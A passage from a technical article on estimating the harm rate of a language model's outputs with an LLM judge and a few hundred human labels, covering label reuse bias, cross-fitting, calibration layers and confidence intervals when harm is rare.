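The correction that Lee and colleagues adapted uses the judge's two error rates, which will usually be too low if they are measured on the labels the judge learned from. For the interpolating judge, both measured rates are zero, so the correction leaves the raw estimate of 6.5% unchanged.

The same problem occurs with a less extreme judge. Suppose fine-tuning reduces the judge's mistakes on the labelled set from 14 false positives to 7 and from 4 false negatives to 2, but doesn't improve it on fresh outputs. The misclassification correction then gives 5.7%, instead of the 4.6% it would give with the true error rates. Plain PPI gives 5.5% instead of 4.5%, and its reported standard error falls from 0.86 to 0.62 points. Both estimates are about a point too high, and the developer couldn't tell this from the output.

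*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking a judge's quality before trusting any correction. The measure is Youden's J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates and is the divisor in the misclassification correction. But using the same labels to fit the judge and to measure its error rates inflates J as well. In this example, J rises from 0.77 to 0.89 while the judge gets no better.

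### From fine-tuning to a single weight

Some ways of reusing labels are much worse than others. The severity depends mostly on how far the labels can make the judge score the labelled outputs differently from other outputs. No published experiment seems to measure how much this double use biases a harm rate estimated with a language-model judge, or how much it lowers the confidence interval's coverage. The ranking below, from most to least severe, therefore rests mainly on reasoning and on experiments with other kinds of predictor.

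Fine-tuning a large model is the worst case, because a model with billions of parameters can nearly memorise 500 examples. The damage also depends on how much other data the model is trained on. Song and colleagues trained a tree-based model to predict house prices, then used its predictions to estimate regression coefficients. The training data contained 1,000 reused labels and either 23,000, 4,600 or 1,000 others. The 90% intervals for the intercept had coverage of 92%, 73% and 47% in those three cases. When they left the reused labels out of training, coverage stayed close to 90%. For one of the four coefficients, coverage never fell below 88% even with the reused labels included. PPI++ did no better than plain PPI when labels were reused, as we would expect from the interpolating judge.

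So this problem is probably smaller for a developer who adds 500 labels to a large public training set than for one who trains only on the 500. A final round of training on the 500 labels alone could undo much of that advantage.

Ten few-shot examples can bias the estimate even though they are only 2% of the labelled set, because developers often choose examples that the judge got wrong. Suppose the developer puts 10 of the 14 false positives into the prompt with their correct labels, and the judge copies those labels when it scores the same responses again. It now flags 20 of the 500 responses, the same number as the humans, so the correction term falls to zero. If the judge still flags 6.5% of the pool, the estimate is as biased as if the judge had memorised the whole set. If the examples also teach the judge something general, its rate on the pool will fall, and only the remaining gap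 between that rate and the true rate is bias.

The examples in a judge's prompt can shift its overall rate for reasons unrelated to using the same labels twice. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) held a set of answers fixed and varied only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the judge's examples. A skew towards "yes" inflated the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one question-answering benchmark and 15.6 on another, while an equal skew towards "no" had no comparable effect. Labels that are not in the prompt can correct this shift, as they would any other judge error.

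One precaution is to remove the few-shot examples from the labelled set, as Chernozhukov and colleagues did with the five examples in their cash-transfer study. But removal distorts the harm rate if the developer chose the examples by their labels. If 20 of 500 labelled responses are harmful, removing five harmful and five harmless ones lowers the rate from 4.0% to 3.1% (15 of 490). The developer should take the examples from a separate source or pick them at random.

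Prompt revision uses the labels less directly, since they do not appear in the prompt, but developers may repeat it dozens of times. *PromptOps* (2026) describes a cycle in which newly checked cases lead to a revised prompt, which then exposes further failures. Each round targets the judge's remaining disagreements with the human labels, so some revisions will fit quirks of particular responses.

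The closest measurement for language-model judges concerns this form of reuse. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) needed a judge to grade from 1 to 5 how faithfully a text reported a set of facts. They labelled 540 texts, repeatedly revised the prompt of one judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, to match those labels, and then tested the final prompt on 108 new texts. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, fell from 0.555 on the tuning texts to 0.350 on the new ones.

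Four other judge configurations used the same final prompt, and their agreement held up on the new texts. Kimi K3, for example, went from 0.712 to 0.711. Exact agreement with the humans fell by 7 points for DeepSeek but rose by 3 to 6 points for the other four, so the new texts were probably no harder. Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting, which fits this pattern. The result also suggests that a prompt can overfit to a particular judge as well as to the labels. But the evidence comes from one judge and 108 texts, and a fall in agreement does not show how far an estimated rate would have moved.

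Picking the best of many judges uses the labels only to choose from a fixed list. Suppose 20 candidates all have the original judge's true error rates, with 18 expected disagreements in 500, and make their mistakes independently. By luck, the best of them will show only about 11 disagreements. The correction term shrinks from 2 points to about 1.1, and the estimate is 0.9 points too high, which is more than one standard error. Real judges tend to make mistakes on the same difficult responses, so the effect should be smaller in practice. It also grows slowly with the length of the list.

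The labels have much less influence when they are used only to choose one threshold. Moving the threshold changes the verdict only on outputs that score close to it, and each changed verdict shifts the correction by 0.2 points.

The PPI++ weight is the mildest case. With a weight λ̂ estimated from the labelled set, the bias is

−Cov(λ̂, average of f over the labelled set).

Both quantities vary between samples on the order of 1/√n, so their covariance is of order 1/n. With 500 labels and scores between 0 and 1, the covariance should be at most about 0.2 percentage points. It is even smaller for a yes-or-no judge, because the weight depends on the difference in harm rate between flagged and unflagged responses, and the expected value of that difference does not depend on how many responses the judge happened to flag.

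Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, warn that fitting even one weight on very few labels may bias the estimate. They also found that PPI++ can do worse than the human labels alone when labels are scarce, which they attribute mostly to noise in the estimated weight. With more labels, the problem largely disappears. In the cash-transfer study, Chernozhukov and colleagues reused labels to choose the weights for combining several predictors, some of them built on a language model's predictions. Their 95% intervals covered the true value 94.7% to 94.8% of the time on average, compared with 95.0% when the prediction was fixed in advance.

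Milder forms of reuse can add up when a developer keeps one labelled set for successive model versions. Fiedler notes that practical guides recommend rerunning a judge on the same human-labelled data whenever the judge changes. Each check does little harm by itself, but a developer who adjusts the judge after every one will, over a year, have revised its prompt many times against the same 500 responses.

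Using the old labels to correct the new version's harm rate also reintroduces the bias of a shared correction, which can be large. For a judge marking biology answers from two models, Fiedler measured a J of 0.18 on one model and 0.53 on the other. In one subject, the wrong model was ranked ahead with high confidence when both models shared a correction.

Labels from the old version are still useful for fitting the judge. Fine-tuning the judge on them and correcting it with a new random sample from the new version avoids double use, unless the two versions give almost identical responses to the same prompts.

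### Checking with fresh labels

A developer who suspects double use can label more outputs, drawn at random from the same pool, and subtract the average residual on these fresh labels from the average residual on the fitted ones. The human labels have the same expected value in both sets, so they cancel on average, and the difference is an unbiased estimate of the bias from double use.

This check takes a lot of labels. For the interpolating judge, the average residual is 0 on the fitted labels and about −2 points on fresh ones. With 200 fresh labels, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points, so the developer could easily miss it. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 700 fresh labels, which is more than the original set. Finding no difference with 100 or 200 fresh labels is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is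 safe.

Understated variance is much easier to detect. The interpolating judge agrees with all 500 labels it learned from, but it should disagree with about 3.6% of fresh ones. The chance that it agrees with all of 100 fresh labels is under 3%. A developer with a small budget should therefore compare disagreement rates as well as average residuals.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* uses a related test to check whether a judge calibrated on one model's labelled outputs stays calibrated on other models. For each other model, it tests whether the average residual is zero on a small labelled sample. The calibration carried over to three of the models but failed for one instructed to be unhelpful, where the average residual was −0.31. Such a failure can come from a change in the outputs rather than from using the same labels twice, so the fresh labels need to come from the same pool as the original ones.

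A developer who can get 700 fresh labels would do better to base the correction directly on them. The usual remedy for a developer who has only the original 500 is cross-fitting.

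## Fitting and correcting the judge with cross-fitting

In cross-fitting, every label helps to fit some judges and to correct another, but never does both for the same judge.

### The procedure

Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, combined cross-fitting with the correction term. For a harm rate, their procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the n labelled outputs at random into K folds of equal size.
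2. For each fold, fit a judge on the labels in the other K − 1 folds. This produces K judges.
3. Score each labelled output with the judge that did not learn from its fold. This is its out-of-fold score.
4. Score the pool with all K judges and average the results.
5. Add the correction term, which is the average of human label minus out-of-fold score over all n labelled outputs.

If f₋ₖ is the judge fitted without fold k, the estimate is

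θ̂ = (1/K) × Σₖ [ (average of f₋ₖ over the pool) + (average of Y − f₋ₖ over fold k) ].

Each bracket is the ordinary corrected estimate for one judge, with fold k as its labelled set. Cross-fitting averages the K estimates, weighting each in proportion to the size of its fold if the folds differ in size.

### Why the estimate is unbiased

Given the labelled outputs in the other folds and any random choices during training, the judge f₋ₖ is a fixed function. The outputs in fold k and in the pool are still random draws from the same population, because the developer sampled them independently and assigned the folds without looking at the outputs.

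Let μₖ be the share of the population that this judge would flag. The average of f₋ₖ over the pool has expected value μₖ, and the average of Y − f₋ₖ over fold k has expected value θ − μₖ, so the sum of the two averages has expected value θ.

This holds whatever the other folds contain, so it also holds on average over the training sets the developer might have drawn. Each bracket therefore has expected value θ, and so does their mean. The brackets are not independent, because the judges share most of their training labels and score the same pool. This dependence affects the variance of the estimate but not its expected value.

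Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that, under independent sampling, the cross-fitted estimate is exactly unbiased at any sample size, "whatever algorithm produces these fits". They otherwise require only finite variances, which scores between 0 and 1 always have. Even if the judge memorises its training labels, the estimate remains unbiased, although the memorisation may make it imprecise.

However, the pool must not be used to fit the judge. A developer breaks this condition by fine-tuning the judge on its own verdicts about pool outputs, or by rewriting the prompt after reading which pool outputs the judge flagged. With 20,000 outputs, the developer can easily set aside a few hundred for such work and leave them out of the pool average.

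The correction term also needs to be computed from the same judges that score the pool. Lee and Kim allow a variant in which a single judge, fitted on all the labels, scores the pool. This is convenient because the developer will probably go on using that judge, but it makes the estimate only approximately unbiased. The pool average then comes from a judge fitted on 500 labels, while the correction comes from judges fitted on 400. If the extra labels lowered the judge's flag rate from 6.5% to 6.2%, the estimate would fall by 0.3 percentage points even though the harm rate was the same.

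Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues trace cross-fitting to a 1986 paper by Anton Schick on semiparametric models, in which the analyst wants one quantity and leaves much of the rest of the distribution unspecified. Econometricians know it mainly from double/debiased machine learning, a method for estimating treatment effects that Chernozhukov and six co-authors published in 2018. That method often requires estimating two unknown functions, one for the outcome and one for each person's chance of treatment, and the errors in the two can combine to bias the result. A developer who picks outputs for labelling at random already knows the labelling probability, so only the judge's errors remain, and the correction term cancels them on average.

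### Five folds of 100 labels

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the judge for the new model version using five folds. The developer trains each of the five judges on 400 labels, then uses it to score the remaining 100 labeled items and the pool of 20,000.

| Fold | Share of pool flagged | False positives in fold | False negatives in fold | Correction term | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 3 | 1 | −2 points | 4.3% |
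| 2 | 6.7% | 2 | 0 | −2 points | 4.7% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 4 | 1 | −3 points | 3.4% |
| 4 | 6.6% | 3 | 1 | −2 points | 4.6% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 2 | 1 | −1 point | 5.5% |
| All | 6.5% | 14 | 4 | −2 points | 4.5% |

The first judge makes 3 false positives and 1 false negative on its fold of 100, so its harm rate there is 2 points above the labellers'. Subtracting this difference gives a corrected estimate of 6.3% − 2% = 4.3%. The mean of the five corrected estimates is 4.5%. When the developer fine-tuned one judge on all 500 labels and reused the same labels for the correction, the estimate was 6.5%, with a standard error of only 0.17 points.

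The single-fold estimates range from 3.4% to 5.5%, but this spread means little because one disagreement shifts a fold's estimate by a point and each estimate has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The standard error of the mean is about 0.86 points if the developer can treat the 500 out-of-fold residuals as independent, which depends on how stable the judges are. Applying the PPI++ weight of 0.51 to the out-of-fold scores gives an estimate of 4.3% and a standard error of 0.68 points.

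The out-of-fold scores also show that fine-tuning did not reduce the number of errors here. The five judges make 14 false positives and 4 false negatives in total, the same as the original judge, although each may agree perfectly with the 400 labels it was fine-tuned on. If fine-tuning had reduced the out-of-fold errors to 5 false positives and 3 false negatives, the standard error with PPI++ would have been 0.53 points. Reaching that precision with the original judge would take about 320 more labels, or 11 hours of reading.

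### Repeating every step that used the labels

Cross-fitting removes the bias only from steps that the developer repeats inside each fold. The developer must be able to produce the judge that scores fold 3 without seeing the labels in fold 3. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) states this requirement for tuning as well as fitting. For a harm judge, it applies to choosing few-shot examples, revising the prompt, setting the threshold, fitting the calibration curve and deciding when to stop training.

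Cross-fitting also applies to choosing between candidate judges. With 20 candidates, the developer should pick, for each fold, the one that agrees best with the 400 labels outside that fold. The choice may differ between folds, and the estimate is still unbiased. If the developer instead cross-fits all 20 and reports the one with the best out-of-fold agreement, every label has influenced the choice and the selection bias returns. That bias was 0.9 points in the earlier example of 20 independent candidates.

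The developer should also fix the folds in advance, because trying several divisions and keeping the most favorable result is another form of selection. Random folds work when outputs are independent, but if many outputs are variants of one attack, they should all go in the same fold.

Prompt revision is the hardest step to repeat for each fold because a person who has read all 500 labels can't start from scratch, as a training script can. An automated prompt optimiser can repeat the step, provided that each run starts from a prompt written before the labels were collected and receives only the labels from the other four folds.

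If the people who wrote the prompt had already seen all the labels, the best solution is to label a new random sample of the pool and treat the original 500 labels as fitting data. If the judge is as good as the one in the example, 300 new labels give a standard error of about 0.88 points, the same as averaging 500 human labels without a judge.

If the developer cannot afford new labels, they can return to the last version of the prompt from before anyone read the labels and cross-fit an automated revision of it. Alternatively, five colleagues who have not seen the labels can each revise that version using a different four of the five folds. If neither is practical, cross-fitting the later steps still removes the bias those steps would add. The developer should then disclose that the prompt was written with the same labels, because cross-fitting cannot remove the bias this causes. That bias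 may be substantial, given how far the agreement of Kochelka and colleagues' tuned judge fell on new texts.

A developer can avoid the problem by choosing in advance 100 of the 500 labels at random for people to read while they write the prompt. The automated steps can then use cross-fitting on the other 400. Every judge may learn from the 100 labels that people read, but the correction term must exclude them. With an equally good judge, this raises the standard error from 0.68 to 0.76 points, which seems acceptable because it lets people improve the prompt freely.

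### What a held-out split costs

A simpler option is a held-out split, where the developer fits one judge on some of the labels and corrects it with the rest. The estimate is unbiased for the same reason as before, and because there is only one judge, the standard error formula for a fixed judge applies unchanged. The developer can also use the fitting labels in any way they like. The drawback is that those labels don't contribute to the correction.

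Splitting the labels can raise the standard error by more than the judge lowers it. If the developer splits the 500 labels in half and the judge is as good as before, PPI++ has a standard error of 0.96 points, compared with 0.88 points from averaging all 500 human labels and ignoring the judge.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for how many labels a developer can use for fitting. With a large pool, a judge reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction of about ρ². For this judge that is about 40%, so a split that uses more than that for fitting does worse than using no judge. The paper also shows how to calculate ρ² from the harm rate and the judge's two error rates, so a developer with rough guesses for these can estimate the saving before labelling anything.

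Combining the held-out estimate with the fitting half's average human label recovers some of the loss. The fitting half is a random sample, so its average is also an unbiased estimate of the harm rate. The two estimates are uncorrelated because the held-out estimate has expected value θ whatever the fitting half contains. Weighting the held-out estimate by 62% and the fitting half's average by 38% reduces the standard error from 0.96 to 0.76 points. Cross-fitting does better, with a standard error of 0.68 points, and fits each judge on 400 labels instead of 250.

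Zrnic and Candès compared cross-fitting, a held-out split and the labels alone on synthetic data in which they controlled how well the features could predict the outcome. They had 10,000 unlabelled points and between 100 and 1,000 labels, and fitted gradient-boosted trees, which are sequences of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. Cross-fitting used ten folds, and the held-out split used half the labels for training. All three methods came close to their target coverage of 90%, and cross-fitting always gave narrower intervals than the split.

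The table shows how much the lower end of the interval varied between trials with 100 labels, measured as a standard deviation.

| Share of the outcome's variance that the features explain | Cross-fitting | Held-out split | Labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Half | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| All | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

When the features explained half the variance, cross-fitting was only slightly more stable than using the labels alone, and the split was much less stable. With useless features, both methods added noise. Neither used a PPI++ weight, which would have limited that noise.

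Their study of deforestation in the Amazon is closer to estimating a harm rate, because it estimates the share of locations that had lost forest. Field visits had established whether forest was lost at 3,192 locations. In each of 100 trials, Zrnic and Candès kept 319, 638 or 957 of these labels, hid the rest, and estimated the share. They used boosted trees to adapt an existing predictor based on satellite images. Cross-fitting used ten folds, and the held-out split used a tenth of the labels for training.

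Cross-fitting gave narrower intervals than either alternative. With 319 labels, the endpoints of its interval had standard deviations of 1.6 and 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.0 and 2.3 for the labels alone and 2.0 and 2.4 for the split. The split's intervals were no more stable than those from the labels alone, even though it used only 10% of the labels for training.

The study also tested training the judge on all the labels and reusing them for the correction. This gave narrower intervals than cross-fitting, but their coverage fell moderately below the 90% target. The shortfall shrank as the number of labels grew. Leaving out the correction term lowered coverage much more. With only 100 trials, a coverage estimate near 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so these results cannot rule out a small shortfall for cross-fitting as well.

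### When reusing all the labels is safe

The advantage of reusing all the labels is that the judge learns from all of them. In Lee and Kim's simulations with 100 labels, fitting one curve to all the labels gave a typical error 7% to 8% lower than using five folds.

Cross-fitting mainly improves the intervals. With 50 labels, it raised coverage from the 58% obtained by reusing the labels to 92% in one design, and from 42% to 91% in the other. With 100 labels, cross-fitting reached about 94% and 93%.

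With 50 labels in Lee and Kim's second design, cross-fitting was about as inaccurate as reuse, and its typical error was more than twice that of the labels alone. This contradicts their conclusion that cross-fitting beat the labels alone in every scenario. But its intervals were also twice as wide as those from the labels alone, so a reader could tell that the predictor was not helping.

Chernozhukov and colleagues give two sets of conditions under which intervals from full reuse become valid as the samples grow. Both require the fitted judge to approach a fixed judge as the number of labels grows, but that fixed judge need not be accurate.

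One set of conditions limits the complexity of the collection of judges that fitting could produce. Complexity here means the number of judges needed to approximate every member of the collection to a given accuracy. Roughly, the logarithm of that number may grow with n but must stay small compared with √n, which is about 22 for 500 labels. A threshold, a PPI++ weight or a straight calibration line should meet this condition, but we have little hope of showing that a fine-tuned language model with billions of parameters does.

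The other set limits the influence of any single label. Suppose the developer replaces one labelled output with a fresh one and refits the judge. The judge's score on the removed output will change, and its scores on unrelated outputs may change too. As the number of labels n grows, the root-mean-square size of each change must shrink faster than 1/√n, which is 0.045 for 500 labels.

The interpolating judge is far from meeting this condition. Its scores match every label it was trained on but differ from 3.6% of new labels. Removing an output from the training set therefore flips the score on that output between 0 and 1 in 3.6% of cases, a root-mean-square change of 0.19. For a judge that gives every output the average of the 500 labels, the root-mean-square change would be only about 0.0006.

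This approach comes from Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern (2022), who proved in *Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators* that sufficiently stable learners need no sample splitting. Their example is bagging, which fits many models to random subsamples of the data and averages their predictions. A label can affect only the models whose subsample includes it. If each subsample contains m of the n labels, each label can affect about m/n of the models, so it can move the average score by at most about m/n.

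That bound is below 1/√n only if m is below √n. With 500 labels, each subsample could contain at most 22 responses and, at a harm rate of 4%, would include fewer than one harmful response on average. The bound describes the worst case, and larger subsamples may work in practice. But bagging a fine-tuned judge would take far more than five training runs, so it makes little sense as a way to avoid cross-fitting.

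For a developer with a few hundred labels, I would reserve full reuse for a single weight or threshold.

 Anything more flexible calls for cross-fitting, or for a held-out split if people have to take part in the fitting.

### Cross-fitting only a calibration layer

Five folds require five fine-tuning runs, and scoring the whole pool with every judge takes 100,000 scores instead of 20,000. To avoid the extra scoring, each judge can score a different random fifth of the pool. Judge k's average over its fifth still has an expected value of μₖ, and the precision hardly changes because the pool contributes so little to the variance.

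Using fewer folds saves training runs, but each judge learns from fewer labels (two-thirds of them with three folds). Zrnic and Candès used three folds when they fine-tuned ResNet50, an image-recognition network, to estimate the share of spiral galaxies in a set of 167,434 images. With 10,000 labels, the endpoints of the cross-fitted interval had a standard deviation of 0.29 points, compared with 0.36 to 0.38 for intervals from a held-out split or the labels alone. This is their closest experiment to fine-tuning a language-model judge, but even its smallest labelled set was twenty times the size of the developer's.

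Leaving the language model as it is and cross-fitting only a calibration layer takes much less computation. The layer is a calibration curve or another small model that adjusts the judge's scores. The language model scores all 20,500 responses once. For each fold, the developer fits the layer on the 400 labels outside that fold and applies it to the scores in that fold and in the pool. Fitting all five layers takes seconds. The estimate is exactly unbiased as long as the language model, its prompt and its other settings did not depend on the labels.

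The layer can be a straight line, a curve that never decreases, or Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no labels. A straight line captures all the information in a yes-or-no verdict, so a more elaborate layer helps only if the judge returns graded scores or the layer has other inputs. Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that linear calibration and PPI++ are equivalent in large samples.

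They also examined whether such a simple layer needs cross-fitting at all. In their simulations, the pool was 16 times the size of the labelled set and about half the outcomes were positive. With 20 labels, nominal 95% intervals from a never-decreasing curve covered the true value 81% to 87% of the time when the curve was fitted on all the labels. Leave-one-out calibration, which is cross-fitting with one label per fold, raised coverage to between 91% and 93%, but it also made the intervals wider and the estimates less accurate. Over 14 combinations of sample size and miscalibration, it improved the accuracy of the curve in only one and never reduced the error of linear calibration by more than 2%.

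Cross-fitting makes little difference for a straight line fitted to hundreds of labels. A flexible curve is riskier when harm is rare, and only 20 of the developer's 500 labeled responses are harmful. Cross-fitting the curve takes almost no extra effort.

Calibration matters most when the judge's scores are on the wrong scale. Van der Laan and van der Laan estimated how often people preferred a model's answers, using 100 human labels and public scores from several automated evaluators. Plain PPI with the raw scores had a mean squared error about 350 times that of the labels alone. Linear calibration reduced the error to 2.4% below that of the labels alone. On a second benchmark, which measured whether answers were correct, the error after calibration was 9.8% below that of the labels alone. The evaluators therefore saved few labels even after calibration.

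The cash-transfer study by Chernozhukov and colleagues shows what richer layers can add. The trial paid 1,000 low-income adults in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month for three years, and another 2,000 adults $50 a month. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted each person's outcomes from a survey taken at the start. In each of 500 repetitions, the researchers resampled the participants, revealed the outcomes of a labelled sample one-tenth the size of each group, and estimated the effect of the larger payment on 14 outcomes. They used ten-fold cross-fitting to fit small models to the language model's predictions, without retraining the language model itself.

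The raw predictions reduced the variance by an average of 19.6% compared with the labels alone. Cross-fitted calibration increased the average reduction to 21.7%, and adding survey answers increased it to 24.4%. The richest version, which also used few-shot predictions and features that the language model generated, increased it to 27.6%. Its reductions ranged from 15.3% to 45.6% across the 14 outcomes, and its 95% intervals had an average coverage of 94.7%. On average, using the raw predictions was equivalent to having about 1.24 times as many labels, and using the richest version was equivalent to having about 1.38 times as many.

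These results come from one trial and one language model, which was trained after the trial's results were public. The researchers also chose the 14 outcomes because their effects were distinguishable from zero in the full sample. The richer versions sometimes used different learners and participants, so the gains do not show how much each added input contributed. Still, the labelled samples contained only about 300 people in total, which suggests a cross-fitted layer can help with as few labels as a harm evaluation typically has.

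A harm judge's layer could similarly combine answers to several prompts with the topic of the conversation and the length of the response. In the cash-transfer study, the best single learner on average was ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero. Its variance reduction was within 0.3 percentage points of that from a weighted combination of all the learners, so a developer can reasonably start with ridge regression.

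A developer who both fine-tunes and calibrates the judge has to keep each fold out of both steps. Fitting one calibration curve to all 500 out-of-fold scores would break this rule, because each fold's labels would help fit the curve applied to that fold. The developer also cannot fit the curve to responses used to train the judge, because the judge scores those more accurately than new ones. For each fold, the developer can fine-tune the judge on 300 of the other 400 labels and fit the curve on the remaining 100. At a harm rate of 4%, those 100 labels would include about four harmful responses, enough to fit a straight line at most.

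## Confidence intervals when labels are few and harm is rare

The cross-fitted estimate of 4.5% for the new model version is unbiased, but a confidence interval must also reflect how much such estimates would vary across repeated samples. This variation is easy to calculate with a fixed judge because the 500 residuals are independent. It is harder with cross-fitting, which makes the residuals dependent. A separate problem is that when harm is rare, a handful of harmful responses determines the whole interval.

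### Judges that share their labels

Each of the five judges is trained on 400 labels, and any two judges share 300 of them. Suppose a labeller wrongly marks a response about medication in fold 1 as harmful, and the four judges trained on fold 1 then flag most responses about medication. Their average scores rise on both the pool and the labelled set, and on average the two changes cancel. But if the labelled set happens to have a larger share of medication responses than the pool, the correction is wrong in four folds at once. The usual standard error does not account for errors shared across folds.

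Zrnic and Candès prove that the usual interval is still valid in large samples if the judges are stable enough. Let f̄ be the average judge, which gives each output the mean of the scores it would receive from many judges, each fitted on a fresh sample of the same size. The condition is that, as the number of labels grows,

√( K × Var( f₋₁(X) − f̄(X) | f₋₁ ) ) → 0,

on average over the training sets the developer might have drawn. In words, the scores of a fitted judge must approach those of the average judge, which need not be accurate. The variance is over outputs X with the fitted judge held fixed, so a difference that raises every score equally does not count.

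The number of folds K matters because each fold holds only n/K labels. Let V be the variance in the condition. The difference between a fitted judge and the average judge adds an error with a standard deviation of about √(KV/n) to that fold's estimate. In the worst case, the errors in all the folds have the same sign, so averaging does not reduce them. Under the condition, even this worst-case error is small compared with ordinary sampling error, which is on the order of 1/√n.

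With five or ten folds, V only has to shrink to zero, at any speed, which is a much weaker condition than the stability needed to reuse all the labels. With leave-one-out folds, K equals n, so V has to shrink faster than 1/n. Even linear regression fails this condition, because with p features and noise variance σ², V is about pσ²/n and KV stays near pσ² as n grows. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and leave-one-out intervals often work even when it fails. A developer who uses five or ten folds doesn't have to rely on that.

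For a yes-or-no judge, V is at most about half the share of outputs on which two independently fitted judges would disagree. If that share were 2%, the worst-case extra error with 500 labels would be √(5 × 0.01/500), or 1 percentage point, which is larger than the reported standard error of 0.86 points. The real effect is probably much smaller, because errors in different folds are unlikely to align so closely. Still, the theory alone does not guarantee that an interval from 500 labels and a fine-tuned language model is valid. Zrnic and Candès acknowledge that stability is hard to verify for complex models and point to their experiments, where coverage was close to the target.

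The developer can at least compare the five judges' verdicts on the pool. Frequent disagreement is a warning of instability, but close agreement is weaker evidence of stability because the judges were fitted on many of the same labels.

If the condition holds, the 95% interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 × √( Var(f̄)/N + Var(Y − f̄)/n ).

For the new model version this gives 4.5% plus or minus 1.7 points, or 2.8% to 6.2%.

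### Two ways to estimate the variance

The method that needs less computation uses only scores the developer already has. The 500 out-of-fold residuals have a variance of 18/500 − 0.02² = 0.0356, which the developer divides by 500. For the pool, the developer averages the five judges' scores on each output, takes the variance of those averages and divides it by 20,000. The residuals account for about 96% of the sum of these two terms.

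Zrnic and Candès use a form of bootstrap instead. They draw a random subset of the labels, as large as one judge's training set, fit a new judge on it, score the labelled outputs that judge did not see, and repeat. The variance of the residuals between labels and scores, taken over all repetitions, replaces the out-of-fold variance, and the average of the new judges' scores on the pool replaces f̄. Their synthetic experiments used 30 repetitions, which would mean 30 more training runs for a developer who fine-tunes the judge.

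Thirty judges approximate the average judge better than five do, and they make the result depend less on how the developer divided the labels. But the bootstrap and the out-of-fold residuals estimate the same two variances, and both omit any error that the folds share. The bootstrap therefore gives no extra protection against unstable judges, and the out-of-fold residuals seem the better choice for a fine-tuned judge.

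A fuller bootstrap does capture that error. The developer resamples the outputs, repeats the whole procedure, including the fitting and the correction, and measures how much the final estimate varies. All copies of an output have to go in the same fold, because otherwise some outputs used to fit a judge would also be used to correct it. Thousands of repetitions are realistic only when the fitted part is a small calibration layer.

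### Coverage on 4,961 prompts

*Causal Judge Evaluation* tested this kind of bootstrap on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five systems answered every prompt: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, Llama 3.1 405B, and a system instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. GPT-5 graded every response for quality from 0 to 100 in place of human raters, so the researchers knew the average each method was meant to estimate.

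Their estimator adds an out-of-fold correction to calibrated judge scores. If S is the judge's raw score and M the number of outputs, labelled or not, it is

θ̂ = (average of f̂(S) over all M outputs) + (average of Y − f̂₋ₖ(S) over the labelled set),

where f̂ is a calibration curve fitted on all the labels and f̂₋ₖ is a curve fitted without the output's own fold. The table gives coverage for eight combinations of 250 to 2,500 prompts with 5% or 25% of them labelled, except for the first row, which covers the whole experiment. The unhelpful system is excluded because the calibration did not carry over to it.

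| Method | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0% |
| Calibrated scores, with the calibration curve treated as fixed | 15% to 52% |
| Calibrated scores, with a jackknife for the curve's uncertainty | 70% to 89% |
| Out-of-fold correction, with 2,000 bootstrap repetitions | 93% to 99% |

The jackknife refits the curve with one fold of labels missing at a time and adds the resulting variation to the standard error. This widens the interval but leaves out the correction term, so any bias in the calibrated scores remains. With 5% of prompts labelled, coverage was 85% for 250 prompts and 70% for 2,500. A remaining bias would produce this drop, because the intervals narrow as the number of prompts grows. The last row of the table changes both the estimate and how its uncertainty is measured, so the experiment doesn't show how well the correction would do with an ordinary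 standard error.

The calibration curve was the main source of uncertainty when labels were scarce. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, it contributed about 90% of the total variance. An interval that treats the curve as fixed omits that variance.

The first term of the estimator uses the curve fitted on all the labels. This lowers the variance but, as in Lee and Kim's variant of cross-fitting, makes the estimate only approximately unbiased. The first term also averages over the labelled outputs used to fit that curve. The resulting bias should be small for a calibration curve and shrink with more labels, and the coverage results show no sign of a problem. Still, averaging the fold curves over the unlabelled outputs keeps the estimate exactly unbiased and takes almost no extra work.

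These were graded quality scores from 0 to 1, and the ordinary systems averaged around 0.75. Harm labels are yes or no, and nearly all are no, so good coverage on these scores does not guarantee good coverage for a harm rate.

### When the labels contain little or no harm

Suppose the true harm rate is 0.1%. A random sample of 500 responses contains no harmful ones with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. The human labels alone then give an estimate of zero with a standard error of zero, so the interval has no width and misses the true rate. The interval includes 0.1% in nearly all the other samples, so a nominal 95% interval covers the true rate about 39% of the time.

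PPI++ also fails when every human label is "harmless". The labels then have no covariance with the judge's scores, so the judge's weight is zero and the estimate is again zero with a zero-width interval. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because every resample of 500 harmless responses is harmless. Plain PPI avoids the zero-width interval, but if the judge's error rates are still 2.9% and 20%, PPI's standard error is about 0.77 points, compared with a true standard error of 0.14 points for the labels alone, and its estimate will often be negative.

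An exact binomial interval handles this case properly. The Clopper–Pearson method, which *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) describes as inverting binomial tests, gives the range of harm rates compatible with the number of harmful responses the labellers found. If the true rate were 0.6%, a sample of 500 would contain no harmful responses only 5% of the time. A developer who finds none can therefore give 0.6% as a 95% upper bound. For a sample of n responses with none harmful, this bound is approximately 3/n.

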